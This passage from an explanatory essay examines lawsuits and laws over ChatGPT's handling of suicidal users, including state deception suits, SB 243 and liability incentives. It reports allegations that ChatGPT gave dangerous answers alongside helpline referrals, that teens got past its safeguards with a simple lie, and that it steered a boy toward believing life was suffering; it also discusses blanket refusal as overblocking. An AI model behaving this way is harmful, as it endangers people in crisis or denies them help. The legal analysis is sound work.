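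The Florida Attorney General goes further and alleges that ChatGPT never refused to take part in Raine's discussions. This allegation and OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals could both be true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still answer the question. Hill's report, however, suggests that ChatGPT refused at least some of the time. The full transcripts should show how often it did. This matters because a user has no safeguard to bypass if the chatbot recommends a helpline but still gives the dangerous answer.

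OpenAI used a related defense when a woman sued over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. The company replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It is harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known about Raine, because its systems had repeatedly flagged his messages.

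California courts have grouped many of the private suits in San Francisco, where the Raines also filed, under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families who are still finding out through those cases whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

Misuse would be an awkward defense in some of the newer cases. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs, announced a suit over the death of a 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems. The suit alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that persuaded him life was suffering. On that account, he did not defeat any safeguard.

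### California's SB 243 and similar laws

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Its definition is broad enough that it may cover general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as friends or partners. Operators may run such a chatbot only if they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and they must publish it. The protocol must include referring users to crisis services when they express suicidal thoughts. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

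New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Neither law makes an exception for users who evade the protocol, so a company must have a protocol even if users lie to get around it. But neither law sets a standard for how well the protocol must resist evasion, so a company could probably comply with one that works only for users who state their distress openly. SB 243's annual reports won't show this failure, because a count of referrals leaves out users whose distress the system missed.

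Another California law, AB 316, prevents companies from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. They can still argue about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, so OpenAI can still argue in California that the user was at fault.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is more explicit about misuse. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use, which, according to the directive's introduction, includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the foreseeable behavior of children. Courts can still reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault.

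### What the states allege

State governments have mostly sued OpenAI over what it told the public. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims, especially to parents, that its products were safe. The states also allege that some guardrails are easy to circumvent.

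When a state sues an AI company for deception, evidence that users bypassed its protections can hurt the company. A family suing over a death has to prove that a defect caused it, so the company can point to what the user did. A state can instead focus on whether the company's statements were misleading. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, and a teenager could get past its protections with a simple lie, that helps to show the statement was false.

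The states also say the harms were foreseeable, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that they want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. A court order could help vulnerable users more than damages could, since it could require a company to fix a weak safeguard before anyone else is hurt.

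OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect," according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The second point is true, and no court should treat every successful bypass as proof of a defect, but it doesn't answer the charge that the company overstated its safeguards. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the suits may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The timing could matter more for what a court orders now than for whether the earlier claims were deceptive.

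Florida's complaint, which combines deception and product liability claims, deals with misuse most directly. The state alleges that ChatGPT was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, both in its intended uses and in other uses OpenAI could have foreseen, and that OpenAI had a duty to warn about dangers from unintended uses. It also objects that linking a child's account to a parent's is optional, so a teenager can avoid the parental alerts by doing nothing. Active protection, which someone has to turn on, usually has this weakness.

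States continue to sue OpenAI over safety. California sued in November, alleging that the company made deceptive safety claims and that its models could put the public at risk (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Oregon then sued over child safety (Campbell, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*, 2026). Other companies face similar claims. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes Kentucky's chatbot suit as a template that other states can adapt to their own consumer protection laws. These allegations are unproven, and outcomes may differ by state.

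### How liability changes what companies build

A rule about responsibility also affects how much a company spends on safeguards. Suppose a new safeguard would prevent ten cases a year in which users bypass the existing one and suffer serious harm, and that courts value each case at $1 million. These figures are invented, and $1 million is far too low for a death. The company compares the cost of the safeguard with the damages it would otherwise pay.

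| Rule | Damages avoided by adding the safeguard | Add it at a cost of $3 million? | Add it at a cost of $7 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays for all harm | $10 million | Yes | Yes |
| The company pays for all harm that a reasonable safeguard would have prevented | $10 million | Yes | Yes |
| The company pays half, because users share the fault | $5 million | Yes | No |
| Any bypass is a complete defense | $0 | No | No |

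If misuse is a complete defense, private lawsuits give the company no financial reason to make its safeguards harder to defeat. The defense may even reward weak safeguards. If a user defeats a safeguard with one false sentence, the company can show the court that sentence in the transcript. A company with no safeguard couldn't argue that the user bypassed one, so even a token safeguard could be more useful as a legal defense than as protection.

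Making the company liable for all harm causes the opposite problem, because it could respond by refusing to discuss suicide at all. Suppose refusing costs the company $1 million in lost business and costs users $15 million in lost help, including support for people in distress, but prevents $10 million of harm. The company will refuse, because it saves $10 million in liability and loses only $1 million, even though everyone together is $6 million worse off. Some of the people who lose a sympathetic conversation may also be in danger, so overblocking can lead to deaths.

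A rule based on reasonable alternative designs handles both problems better, because a court can consider what users would lose. In this example, a $7 million safeguard would be a reasonable alternative, but a blanket refusal would not. However, the rule depends on the quality of the evidence, and a jury that has just heard about a teenager's death may find almost any missing safeguard reasonable in hindsight. A company that expects this will still block too much. Safe completions reduce the conflict somewhat, since withholding the most dangerous details takes little away from honest users.

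When a user is partly at fault, courts usually reduce damages, in part to encourage people to take care. That reason hardly applies here, because the prospect of losing a lawsuit is unlikely to make a person in a suicidal crisis more careful. The company is also the only party that can test the safeguard beforehand and see how often it fails across millions of conversations. Some reduction may still be fair when a calm adult worked hard to defeat a sound safeguard, but it is hard to justify when a child in distress told a simple lie.

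Liability could also discourage monitoring. The Raines can cite hundreds of flagged messages only because OpenAI was looking for signs of self-harm. A company that never looked would leave less evidence of what it knew. Laws that require a detection protocol partly remove this incentive, because failing to look is itself a violation. Courts could help by refusing to excuse a company's ignorance when a reasonable monitoring system would have found the danger.
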